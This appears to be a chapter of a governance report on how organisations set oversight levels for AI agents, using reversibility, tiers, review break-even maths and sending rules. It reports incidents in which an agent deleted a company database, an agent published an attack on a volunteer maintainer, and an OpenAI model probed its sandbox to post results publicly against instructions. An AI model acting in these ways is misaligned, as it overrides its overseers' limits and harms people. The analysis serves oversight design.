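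Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced a fix, but the fifth step still applies. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon. If a company suffered the same loss today and noticed it on Monday morning, the 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday.

When the university assistant marks an application "incomplete", whether the action can be undone depends on how much time has passed. An officer can change the status back, and nobody outside will know until the nightly job runs, so the action is restorable for a few hours. Once the applicant has received the email, the university can only compensate by sending a correction. Once the system has withdrawn the application, someone has to reopen it by hand, and the course may already be full. The test should also confirm that changing the status back stops the 14-day countdown to withdrawal.

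The third step matters here too. Suppose the applicant withdraws and an officer records this in the same status field. An undo that writes back "complete" without checking the field first would reinstate the withdrawn application.

Anyone who undoes an action also needs to know which effects will remain. *Task-State Governance* describes a screen that shows, before a rollback, which steps the software will reverse and which effects it can't repair. The screen is meant to prevent what the paper calls a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

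### When compensation is enough

One objection is that restoration is too high a standard. Businesses routinely correct wrong invoices with credit notes and wrong shipments with returns. If an undo is valuable because it turns an error into a cost, a refund does the same, and a firm can budget for refunds. The five-class scheme partly addresses this objection by letting an agent take compensable actions within a budget approved beforehand. That is enough protection for an order of printer paper that the supplier will cancel for a small fee.

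Compensation is not enough when the harm occurs before the correction. On the Saturday after PocketOS lost its database, according to Crane, people came to collect their rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours.

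Crane wrote his account in anger and before the data was recovered, so his forecast that the billing problems would take weeks to fix may have been too pessimistic. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports an apparently complete recovery and quotes Crane's post about it from the following Monday. The technical recovery went very well, but it came two days too late to help the people at the rental counters.

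Whether an action counts as compensable also depends on who judges the result. *Can You Undo It?* requires the remaining difference to be acceptable to the "principal", the actor whose authority and means of recovery are being assessed. This will usually be the organisation that made the mistake. A university might consider a wrongly withdrawn application fully corrected once it has reopened it, but an applicant who has since accepted a place elsewhere would disagree. Before rating an action as compensable, an organisation should work out what the affected person will have lost by the time the correction arrives. If a refund or an apology can't make up for that loss, the action belongs in a higher class.

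## Setting the level of control from role, task, system and risk

An organisation that knows whether it can undo an action still has to decide whether an AI system may take that action alone. A home insurer would try to recover a mistaken payment of either $150 or $20,000 by asking for the money back, but it would be unwise to let its claims assistant make both payments without a check. The decision also depends on whose authority the assistant uses, what the payment is for and which system the assistant works in.

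### The four control levels

At the lowest control level, proceed and log, the assistant acts and the software keeps a record for someone to check later. Dayos, a company that automates office work, handles about 60% of its own IT tickets this way, including password resets, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). No engineer sees the fix beforehand, but the employee who asked for help confirms it and a reviewer later audits a sample.

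At the next level, "proceed and notify", the assistant acts and immediately tells a named person, who can still reverse the action. Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, adds that this person needs enough time to reverse it. For example, a letter could wait in the outbox for half an hour so that the person can stop it.

Sign-off first means that a person must permit each action before it happens. The organisation also needs a rule for when nobody answers. IMDA recommends refusing the action. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. For a payment, the safe default is not to pay, because if the money went out when the time ran out, the reviewer would only have been notified of it.

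At the strictest level, "not delegated to AI", a person takes the action, although the assistant may gather the documents for it. The organisation should remove the assistant's permission to act, because a written instruction is easier to bypass than an access control. Bahidika's top tier, "Forbid", covers both these actions and those that several people must authorise. But an agent that may release a payment once two managers agree is working under two-person sign-off.

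The strictest level suits decisions that a person has to make and changes that would let an agent loosen its own controls. An irreversible action doesn't automatically need that level. For example, a manager can sign off the release of a patient's file to a hospital.

### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose an insurer's AI claims assistant enters $120 as the settlement for food that spoiled when a freezer failed. It is working in the live claims system for a handler who may settle claims of up to $200, and the payments software pays the claimant that evening. The insurer has decided to let such entries proceed and to log them.

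Role covers whose authority and account the assistant uses. If the handler's limit were $100, someone with a higher limit would have to approve the same $120 entry. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more permission than they have themselves. The account also matters, because if the assistant used the claims director's, the software would accept an entry of $120,000 as well as one of $120. Bahidika similarly suggests requiring approval for an email that an agent sends from an executive's account.

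An assistant given the same limit as a person can still have too much authority. A claims handler who settles 20 claims a day, with a limit of $200 per claim, can commit at most $4,000 a day. An assistant with the same limit could settle 2,000 claims in a day and commit $400,000. It therefore also needs a limit on the total, which Bahidika calls an action budget. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, sets one for the agent that runs its monthly payroll. According to IMDA, before each run the human resources director issues a digital credential that caps the bank transfer at base salary plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms.

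The task is what the output is used for. The assistant might calculate the same $120 figure for a payment or for a letter accusing the claimant of exaggerating her loss. If the figure is $40 too low, the payment leaves her $40 short, but the letter accuses her of dishonesty based on a wrong number, so it needs sign-off even though the calculation is the same. Stanford's *Know Your Risks*, a guide to classifying AI systems, makes a milder version of this distinction by rating systems that only provide internal information below those that inform internal decisions. A system's purpose can also change when its software doesn't, so Stanford is right to ask owners to keep reassessing its scope.

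"System" means where the output goes. Putting the $120 in a private note for the handler is ordinary assistance. In a training copy of the claims system, the assistant could enter $12,000 and do no harm, because nobody gets paid. IMDA reports that Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy lets users set looser controls for prototypes without live credentials than for projects connected to live infrastructure. But a training copy that still sends its payment file to the bank is a live system, even if it is labelled "test".

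Risk covers the size of the harm, how many people it reaches, whether it can be undone and how much time there is for review. After a storm, an insurer's AI assistant might misread one policy clause and repeat the mistake across 3,000 freezer claims overnight. Each payment would be within the claims handler's limit, but the insurer would have to contact 3,000 people. The insurer could require sign-off on the first few claims of a new kind, or on the whole batch.

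Unlike the other parts of risk, time pressure can make sign-off impossible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If a burst pipe will ruin a floor within an hour and the on-call handler takes two hours to respond, the insurer can't rely on sign-off. It can either authorise certain actions beforehand or leave emergencies to people who can respond faster.

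*Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls such advance permission an action envelope and says the actions inside it should be reversible within a tolerable time. A plumber's visit doesn't meet that condition, because the insurer can't get the fee back. But if the insurer allows only approved plumbers and caps each visit at $500, it can lose no more than that on a visit, and a night's delay could easily cost more.

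### Where the published schemes disagree

Bahidika sorts individual actions by stakes and reversibility into four tiers: "Auto", "Notify", "Approve" and "Forbid". AWS uses similar criteria but has only three tiers, the strictest of which is approval. Stanford rates whole systems as low, moderate or high risk and separately lists actions that always need a person's approval.

Singapore's framework lists factors that affect how likely and how serious a failure is, and recommends human approval at certain checkpoints, but it has no tiers of its own. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version on 22 January. Version 1.5, released in May and updated in June, added the case studies from Dayos and other companies. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that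 a minister told parliament in October that the government was reviewing its guidance on agents, so the framework is likely to change again.

The table applies the four schemes to the same actions. AWS gives criteria but doesn't list examples, so its column shows the result of applying those criteria to each action.

| Action | Bahidika | AWS | Stanford | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a customer a standard reply | Notify | Approve, if a sent message counts as irreversible | Human approval | Human approval |
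| Issue a small refund | Approve | Autonomous, if the firm can easily recover the money | Human approval | Human approval |
| Correct a misspelled product name in the official stock database | Notify | Autonomous | Human approval | No listed checkpoint |
| Make a clinical decision | Forbid | Approve | High-risk system with human oversight | Human approval |

Standard replies show the problem with treating all irreversible actions alike. Stanford requires approval for external communications, and IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need it. A shop that confirms 10,000 orders a day would have to check 10,000 messages, unless it counted approval of the template as approval of them all. Bahidika's "Notify" tier is more practical, though that scheme isn't consistent either, since its "Approve" tier includes external communications sent on a user's behalf.

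Bahidika's table of examples puts refunds under "Approve", but one of the paper's scenarios lets a retail assistant issue refunds up to a small limit and describes a mistaken refund as reversible. IMDA lists payments among the actions that could need approval, but elsewhere describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. An organisation that copies a single row from either scheme would miss that both allow a spending limit.

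Stanford uses risk classes to set the oversight a system needs, and a separate list to identify which actions need approval. The university puts admissions screening in its high-risk class, so an assistant that scores applications would need an annual review and a tested way to shut it down, even if it spent most of its time drafting replies about fees. Staff would use the list to decide which of those replies need approval.

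The class definitions are also ambiguous, because a system can match more than one. A system belongs to a class, whether low or high, if it has "any of the following" features. An assistant that can only read files has a low-risk feature, but if those files are patient records, it may also have a high-risk one. The sensible reading is that a system belongs to the highest class it matches.

Labels for actions can be just as ambiguous. Dayos automates "access requests" but bars its agent from "permission modifications", although granting access usually modifies a permission. The company presumably has a more precise rule for distinguishing the two. Anyone borrowing its tiers would need to write one, for example by listing which systems the agent may grant access to.

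### What Bahidika's pilot measured

Bahidika applied the four tiers to failures from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. The April 2026 snapshot contained 1,449 incidents. Annotators had classified 214 of them under a detailed scheme from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and 177 of those had usable entries for both the system's autonomy and the harm. Bahidika used those entries to assign 121 incidents to "Auto", 9 to "Notify", 6 to "Approve" and 41 to "Forbid".

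The 41 incidents in the top tier are exactly those in which tangible harm occurred, because the conversion puts every such incident there. The result therefore shows how often these incidents caused tangible harm, but not that anyone could have identified the dangerous actions beforehand. An insurer choosing a control level doesn't know how an action will turn out, and under Bahidika's method a reckless action that happened to hurt nobody could be assigned to "Auto".

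The pilot also replaces reversibility with autonomy, so it doesn't test the two criteria the tiers are supposed to be based on. In an earlier set of 72 incidents, which annotators had classified under an older scheme, only 7% fell in the top tier, compared with 23% in the pilot. Bahidika attributes the difference to the categories of harm and the mix of incidents.

The paper classifies 15 of the 41 harmful incidents in two contradictory ways. These incidents involved systems with low autonomy, which Bahidika defines as a person approving each consequential action. The conversion puts them in "Forbid", but the analysis of what the framework would have changed puts them in "Notify". Notification would add little if a person had already approved the action. The claim that the framework would probably have prevented or reduced harm covers only the other 26 incidents, and it assumes perfect enforcement.

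Agreement between annotators was fairly good. Three people classified overlapping groups of incidents, and Bahidika measured how often their entries led to the same tier, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The three pairs of annotators scored 0.58, 0.77 and 0.75, although the last pair had only eight incidents in common. These scores suggest that people can describe a past incident consistently, but judging a proposed action is harder because nobody knows the outcome yet.

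### Adding up scores or letting the worst factor decide

Some organisations score several risk factors and add up the results. For example, the insurer might score each action from 1 to 5 on four factors and require sign-off when the total reaches 10.

| Action | Money at stake | People affected | Difficulty of undoing | Urgency | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire drying equipment for six flooded flats, with free cancellation until noon | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 | Sign-off |
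| Email a claimant's medical report to a building contractor | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 8 | Proceed |

The medical report goes out without a check because it involves no money, affects one person and isn't urgent. These low scores offset the highest possible score for difficulty of undoing, although they don't make the disclosure easier to take back. Urgency causes the opposite problem for the equipment hire, adding three points and pushing it into a queue for sign-off, even though sign-off may come too late when a request is urgent.

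The alternative is to set the level of control by the worst factor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, has an agent stop for a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds its budget. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies the same idea in reverse, allowing full autonomy only if an action is easy to undo, can do little harm, can be checked independently and gives an attacker little chance to influence it.

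A worst-factor rule catches the medical report, but it can also stop many harmless actions. Nobody can unsend a thank-you note, so the handbook's rule would require approval for it. The insurer can avoid this by scoring the harm that would remain after the best available repair, instead of scoring reversibility separately. A duplicate thank-you note would score 1. A disclosed medical report would still score 5, because deleting it wouldn't make the contractor forget what he read. The insurer can then use the worst of the remaining scores to decide whether the action needs sign-off, and consider separately whether there is time for it.

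### When sign-off is worth its cost

For the many actions that are riskier than sending a thank-you note but less risky than sending a medical report, an organisation can compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *d* the share of errors a reviewer catches and *c* the cost of one review.

Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a review, the organisation pays *c* every time and still suffers the loss when the reviewer misses an error, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The review is therefore worth its cost when:

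*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability estimates, uses a simpler version that assumes a review prevents the whole loss. Under that version, a 30% chance of a fault justifies a review that costs 20% of the loss, but not one that costs 40%.

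Suppose the insurer's assistant gets 2% of its $150 payments for spoiled food wrong, and each error loses the whole payment. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and each review costs $3, a review saves an average of 0.02 × $150 × 0.6 = $1.80. That is less than the review costs, so the assistant should make these payments without sign-off.

Now suppose the assistant prepares $20,000 payments for damaged roofs and gets 0.5% of them wrong. A review costs $10 and is worth 0.005 × $20,000 × 0.6 = $60, so the insurer should require sign-off. Roof claims need checking and food claims don't, even though the assistant makes errors four times as often on food claims. At these costs, reviewing food payments would be worthwhile only if more than about 1 in 30 were wrong, compared with 1 in 1,200 for roof payments.

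All these figures are invented, and a real insurer would struggle to measure some of them. The assistant's own confidence is a poor substitute for *p* unless someone has compared it with actual outcomes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* points out that software can give reliable confidence scores for small pieces of text without giving a reliable score for the whole document.

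The value of *d* depends on how reviewers work. If they approve roof payments by reflex and catch only 5% of errors, a review is worth $5, less than its $10 cost. The insurer should then improve the review, add another check or stop the assistant from handling payments of that size. It should not let the assistant pay for roofs alone, because without review it expects to lose $100 per claim.

The delay a review causes also depends on how much other work is waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of offices that use AI, includes this delay. Longer reviews catch more errors, but each extra minute catches fewer than the last. When the queue grows, only riskier drafts justify a reviewer's time. An insurer that sets its review threshold on a quiet day may find after a storm that it is checking too many small claims while people with uninhabitable homes wait.

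### Where the break-even rule fails

The rule uses averages, so it can favour skipping a review even when an error would cause a loss the organisation couldn't afford. Suppose a change to the insurer's shared payment file has a one-in-a-million chance of sending $50 million to the wrong accounts, which could bankrupt the company. If reviewers catch 60% of such errors, each review prevents an average loss of $30. A review costs $40, so under the rule the change wouldn't need sign-off.

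The insurer also cannot realistically know that the chance is one in a million. Even if it had watched 10,000 of these changes and seen no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would make a review worth $9,000. For losses this large, the insurer should require sign-off without waiting for a better estimate.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* shows mathematically that when the same cases are hard for both the machine and the reviewer, multiplying the average error rate by the average share of errors that reviewers miss underestimates the rate of undetected errors.

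Suppose half of the roof claims are easy and half are hard. The assistant makes no errors on the easy claims and gets 1% of the hard ones wrong. Reviewers would miss 20% of errors on easy claims and 60% on hard ones. Averaged across all claims, the error rate is 0.5% and the miss rate is 40%, as in the earlier example. But all of the assistant's errors are on the hard claims, where reviewers catch only 40%, so the review is worth $40 rather than $60. It still covers its cost here, but it might not if the margin were smaller. The insurer can get a better value for *d* by measuring what share of the assistant's own errors reviewers catch, since errors planted at random may be easier to spot.

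Errors can also spread from one unreviewed action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a model of the same trade-off. If the harm from one unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, nothing is worth reviewing under the simple rule. In the paper's example with spreading errors, the lowest-cost policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The model is illustrative and doesn't use estimates from real agents. The same reasoning supports checking the first few storm claims, because a reviewer who finds the misread clause early can prevent thousands of repeats.

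A more basic objection is that the rule includes only the losses someone has put in *L*. If the insurer includes only its own money, wrongly refusing a claim looks like a saving, even when a family can't afford to repair its home. Including the claimant's loss partly corrects this, but some duties apply whether or not a check saves more than it costs. If the insurer has promised to keep medical records confidential, the $3 cost of checking addresses doesn't excuse breaking that promise. Similarly, a rule that two people must approve large payments still applies when the second person's time becomes expensive.

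*Builder, Defender, Breaker* likewise reserves some decisions for people, including changing an agent's limits, disabling a control and accepting the remaining risk. It makes sense to apply duties, authority limits and limits on catastrophic loss first, and use the break-even rule only for the actions that are left.

### Twelve actions of an insurer's claims assistant

As an illustration, the table below classifies actions for the insurer in the earlier examples, where handlers may settle claims of up to $200. Another insurer could reasonably choose differently.

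| Action | Control level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a surveyor's report for a handler | Proceed and log | The handler has the report and decides what to use |
| Look up the price of a dishwasher online | Proceed and log | The search contains the model number and nothing about the customer |
| Confirm to a claimant that her claim has arrived | Proceed and log | Nobody can unsend the message, but its fixed text makes no promise |
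| Pay $150 for spoiled food | Proceed and log | The payment is within the handler's limit, a review costs more than it saves, and a daily cap limits repeated errors |
| Change the reserve, the money set aside for a claim | Proceed and notify | Finance staff can correct it before they prepare the monthly accounts |
| Ask a claimant for a missing photograph | Proceed and notify | The email waits for half an hour, so the handler can stop it |
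| Send an approved plumber to a burst pipe at night, for up to $500 | Proceed and notify | The damage would grow while the assistant waited for an answer |
| Change the bank details on a claim | Sign-off first | The next payment goes to the new account, and the insurer may not get it back |
| Send a medical report to an outside specialist | Sign-off first | Nobody can take back a disclosure to the wrong person |
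| Pay $20,000 for a damaged roof | Sign-off first | A review is worth more than it costs, and a manager with authority for that amount must give it |
| Refuse a claim | Not delegated to AI | The insurer has promised claimants that a person will decide every refusal |
| Raise its own payment limit | Not delegated to AI | The assistant would be loosening its own controls |

The insurer's rules are looser than some published schemes. Stanford's list requires approval for external communications, spending and updates to systems of record. That covers five of the seven actions the insurer lets proceed, all but the summary and the price search. Bahidika's examples also put refunds, the nearest equivalent to the $150 payment, under "Approve". The insurer can defend sending the confirmation message without approval because a mistake in it would do little harm. Its case for the $150 payment depends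 on the 2% error rate. If a new type of claim pushed that rate to 5%, a review would be worth $4.50 and the insurer should start requiring sign-off.

The request for a photograph should also move up to sign-off if the claims software automatically closes any claim still missing a photograph 30 days later.

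## Sending and publishing

The insurer lets its assistant confirm that a claim has arrived but requires sign-off before the assistant emails a medical report, although nobody can unsend either message. Once a message is sent, the recipient may act on it and will usually assume that the institution meant it, because it carries the institution's name. A recall can remove an unread email from some inboxes, but it doesn't help once the recipient has read the message.

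One question settles most doubtful cases: who can see the message, in whose name, and what may they do because of it?

### Messages that don't look sent

An assistant's email can need a check even if it never leaves the company. If an assistant mistakenly tells 6,000 employees that the office will close on Friday, they will read the email as an instruction from their employer, and many will cancel trains and childcare before a correction arrives. The assistant could send the canteen menu to the same list without a check, because a mistake in it would only affect lunch plans.

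Whether an edit to a shared draft needs a control point depends on who can open the draft. Suppose an AI sales assistant revises a quote in an online document that the sales team shared with the customer last month. The price reads £52,000 for ten minutes, until a manager corrects it to £58,000. The document is marked "draft", but a customer who has seen the lower price will bargain from it, and the version history may still show it. The assistant should work in a private copy, and a person should move the finished text into the shared document.

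The public can't see a scheduled post until it goes out. If a museum's AI assistant schedules an announcement of free entry for nine o'clock on Thursday, the action is restorable until then and irreversible afterwards, in the terms of *Can You Undo It?* The museum should require sign-off when the assistant schedules the post, because the post will then go out without further action. If a manager approves it on Monday and a burst pipe closes the building on Wednesday, the announcement will still go out on Thursday, so someone also needs to check the queue each morning.

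A calendar invitation sends a message as well as booking time. Suppose an assistant invites an employee, in her manager's name, to a meeting called "Redundancy consultation". She and every colleague who can see her calendar would learn from the title that she may lose her job. They would not learn this if the assistant only marked an hour in the manager's own calendar as "busy". Most invitations are harmless, so an organisation could let the assistant invite colleagues and notify the manager, but require sign-off for invitations that include outside guests or concern personnel matters.

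Approval of a template doesn't cover text the assistant adds to it. A housing association might answer repair requests with fixed text saying that it will be in touch within three working days. To make the reply friendlier, somebody lets the assistant add one sentence, and it writes, "We're sorry about your boiler and will have it working tonight." Nobody approved that promise, but the tenant may turn down a neighbour's spare room because of it. The association should either treat the whole reply as generated text or have the assistant choose from a list of approved sentences.

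A message can accept terms without stating them. Suppose a supplier writes, "We can make 400 chairs at £31 each. Shall we start?" and the assistant answers, "Yes, that works." Someone who checks only the answer can't tell that the supplier will treat it as a £12,400 order and buy the wood. Someone who can see both messages needs to approve the answer before the assistant sends it, whether or not it would create a contract.

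Futurium's *The Interposition Problem*, an individual's post on a European Commission website, gives a similar example. A user tells an agent to "handle my inbox for the week", and it sends a reply committing the user to a meeting or a financial arrangement. The post argues that the user authorised the agent in general but did not decide to make that commitment. It would go beyond requiring sign-off and forbid agents from making binding contractual commitments on their own, even if the user consents. That seems too strict for an order of printer paper, since a company can cap the amount spent and cancel the order, but the inbox example shows why a broad instruction is a poor substitute for a list of permitted replies.

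### Live chat

In a live chat, the customer reads each answer as soon as the system produces it, so there is no draft to check. Having an employee read every answer first could make the chat as slow as email. The company therefore has to decide before the conversation starts which subjects the system may discuss and which sources it may use, and hand some questions to a person. For example, a gym's chatbot could give the opening hours freely, quote the cancellation terms word for word from an approved page and pass any request to waive a fee to the staff.

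Those limits need to be tighter when customers have more reason to believe the answers. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* contrasts a chatbot that retrieves office hours on a public webpage with one inside a customer's account that addresses her by name. Even if both run on the same model, the second gives her more reason to think the answer applies to her, and its mistakes are more likely to cost her money.

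A wrong answer can also reach people other than the one who asked. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the support bot for the code editor Cursor invented a company policy in April 2025, and the news spread before the company corrected it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that travellers could claim the reduced rate after their trip by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada offered such fares, but its policy, which the chatbot linked to in its answer, excluded requests made after the trip.

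Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for about C$795 and C$845, and applied for the refund within a week. Months of emails followed. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the company still did not pay, and Moffatt took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treated a chatbot's statement to a customer as a case of negligent misrepresentation. This requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, the customer reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. None of these requires the chatbot to have had any power to act. As far as the decision records, it did not change a fare or a booking or pay anything out, and it was the customer who bought the tickets. Anyone sorting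 AI systems by verb would have classed this chatbot as harmless because it only gave information.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called that "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The page with the correct information did not help Air Canada, because customers have no reason to check one part of a company's site against another.

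The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees. It set the damages at roughly the discount the chatbot had described, so the airline paid much the same as if it had honoured the answer, although the tribunal did not enforce the chatbot's statement as a promise.

The decision doesn't establish that companies must pay for every wrong answer. It came from a small claims tribunal, and Air Canada defended itself badly. The airline didn't explain why it shouldn't be responsible for its representatives, and it relied on contract terms without submitting a copy. A company that showed the customer clear terms might do better. But arguing only that the chatbot lacked authority would be unwise because, according to Mondaq, this may settle whether a statement changed the customer's terms but leave open whether she reasonably relied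 on it.

A court in China reached the opposite result in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, a user surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When he challenged it, the system offered to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did. The law firm Gowling WLG puts the offer at ¥100,000. The court dismissed his claim, holding that an AI system can't make a legally binding statement of intent by itself and that the developer had not authorised it to make one for the company. Neither side appealed.

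The two decisions can be reconciled. The Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, and Gowling WLG describes the Chinese courts' approach as based on fault too. The facts also differed. Air Canada's chatbot was explaining the airline's own rules on its own website, whereas Liang had asked about an unrelated university. An organisation whose assistant answers questions about its own fees and deadlines is in Air Canada's position rather than the Chinese developer's.

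A message can also harm people who never asked for it. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich held that Google is directly liable when its AI search summaries make false statements that damage a company's reputation (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not use the legal protection that search engines have for other people's pages. The ruling is not final, and Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google would appeal. If the ruling stands, a company that publishes AI summaries will have to consider how readers may treat the people and firms described, as well as what readers may do for themselves.

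### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own machines. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him (Willison, 2026).

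The post was about 1,100 words long and accused Shambaugh by name of gatekeeping. He had closed the proposal for ordinary reasons, which he explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*: Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. A follow-up post, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), listed the next steps, which included watching for Shambaugh's response and possibly appealing to the other maintainers.

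An anonymous person later claimed to be the agent's operator, and Shambaugh published their statement. They said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog frequently about its work and answer comments without asking first. They denied ordering an attack or reading the post before it appeared. Nobody has verified the statement, and the only activity records come from GitHub. Those records show the agent working at regular intervals for 59 hours, and Shambaugh found that it published the post 8 hours in.

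He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are the estimates of the man the post attacked, though he also sets out the evidence against his preferred explanation. There is fairly good evidence that software wrote and uploaded the text, and it probably did so without being told to attack him, but that second point is unproven.

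According to the statement, the operator wanted a blog so they could read about the agent's work there instead of receiving messages. The blog therefore served as an activity log, but it was public, so each entry was a publication in which the agent could name anyone it had dealt with. If the agent had written the same entries in a private folder, they would have been ordinary assistance, and the operator could have read the attack and deleted it. A rule that held back any post naming a living person would have stopped this one for review. That would have protected Shambaugh only if the operator was willing to reject the post, which is doubtful if the operator had ordered the attack. An organisation can reduce that risk by having someone other than the person running the agent review posts.

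The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh estimates, without a systematic count, that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where somebody had linked directly to its post and not to his account or the full discussion. This illustrates how a correction may not reach the people who read the original.

### The model that posted to GitHub

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a faster method. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment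 meant to block outside access, and then opened pull request 287 on the public site.

According to OpenAI, people set the task and limited where the results could go, and the model got past that limit. The post does not mention anyone approving the submission. OpenAI is describing its own model, but its account is more credible on the failure of its safeguards because it is admitting a fault.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The disclosure seems to have harmed nobody, and it helped the other contestants. But OpenAI could no longer choose whether or when to publish its method.

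Hsu and colleagues classify opening a pull request as internal writing, which suits a company's private code. On a public site, anyone can read a pull request as soon as the agent opens it, so it should count as external communication even if nobody accepts the code. The sandbox had seemed adequate with earlier models, which searched less persistently for weaknesses and gave up on the submission. An organisation that relies on a technical barrier to keep an agent's work private should retest that barrier whenever it changes the model.

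### Checking each message or approving in advance

An organisation can check every message before it goes out, or it can approve the wording, recipients and topics once and let the assistant send any message that fits them. A newsroom usually checks each article because each one is different.

An editor who checks every article can still miss an invented fact. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the attack on Shambaugh and quoted sentences he had never written. It later admitted that AI had produced the quotations, and 404 Media reported that the site had pulled the article. Shambaugh guesses that the reporters asked a chatbot for quotations and that it made some up when it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI tools. An editor can read a false quotation several times without suspecting it, because it fits the story. To catch it, someone has to look for the quoted words in the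 source, and the newsroom should hold the article if they can't find them.

Advance approval suits only a small part of a newsroom's work, such as local election results. An editor can approve a template sentence for announcing winners and choose the data feed that supplies the names and votes. The template prevents invented quotations, but if two columns in the feed are swapped, the newsroom will announce the wrong winner in every ward. Someone checking each result might notice that a well-known councillor had been wrongly reported as losing. The newsroom could keep the template and have someone compare a few results with the official count before publishing the rest.

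Suppose a public agency sends 8,000 letters a month telling people that their housing payment will change. Spending one minute checking each letter would take 133 hours a month. A clerk would notice a garbled sentence but might miss an error that affects many letters in the same way. If a fault in the rent data cuts 900 payments in a month instead of the usual 40 or so, each letter still looks reasonable by itself. The agency would do better to approve the template and have someone check the totals before each batch goes out.

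A letter with approved wording can still go to the wrong person, so the agency should also fix who may receive each template, for example only the claimant, at the address on file. That prevents the assistant from sending a letter to an address it found in an email, but it won't help if the claimant has moved and nobody has updated the record. A limit on topics has a similar weakness, because it depends on someone or something correctly deciding what each incoming message is about.

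Suppose a claimant writes, "I think this decision is wrong", which may count as an appeal under the agency's rules. The assistant treats it as a question about appeals, sends her the approved leaflet on how to appeal and marks the message as answered. A clerk who read the reply would probably let it through, because the wording, recipient and topic are all correct. But if nobody passes her message to the appeals team, she could miss the deadline while believing that she had met it. Mondaq warns that chatbots can receive a message that invokes a legal right without sending it where the law expects it to go.

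The agency can catch this only by checking incoming messages as well as outgoing ones. It could send a person any message that disputes a decision, even when an approved reply exists. Each letter could also include a reference number and a way to reach staff, so that a claimant can challenge it without access to the agency's software, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends.

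## Approving, and recommendations that work as decisions

A letter that announces a decision wrongly can do harm, but the decision itself usually matters more. An AI system can take part in a decision in four ways. Suppose a woman applies for an £8,000 loan. The system can summarise her payslips and bank statements for a loan officer. It can score her, for instance by putting her chance of repaying at 71%. It can recommend that the lender refuse her. Or it can grant or refuse the loan itself, so that she gets the money or a rejection before any officer opens her file.

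A good summary contains only what the officer could find in the file. A score adds a judgement about the applicant, and a recommendation adds the lender's policy on what to do about that judgement. A summary can report that an applicant spends £410 a month on rent, but adding the phrase "she is living beyond her means" turns it into a low score expressed in words.

### How a score becomes the decision

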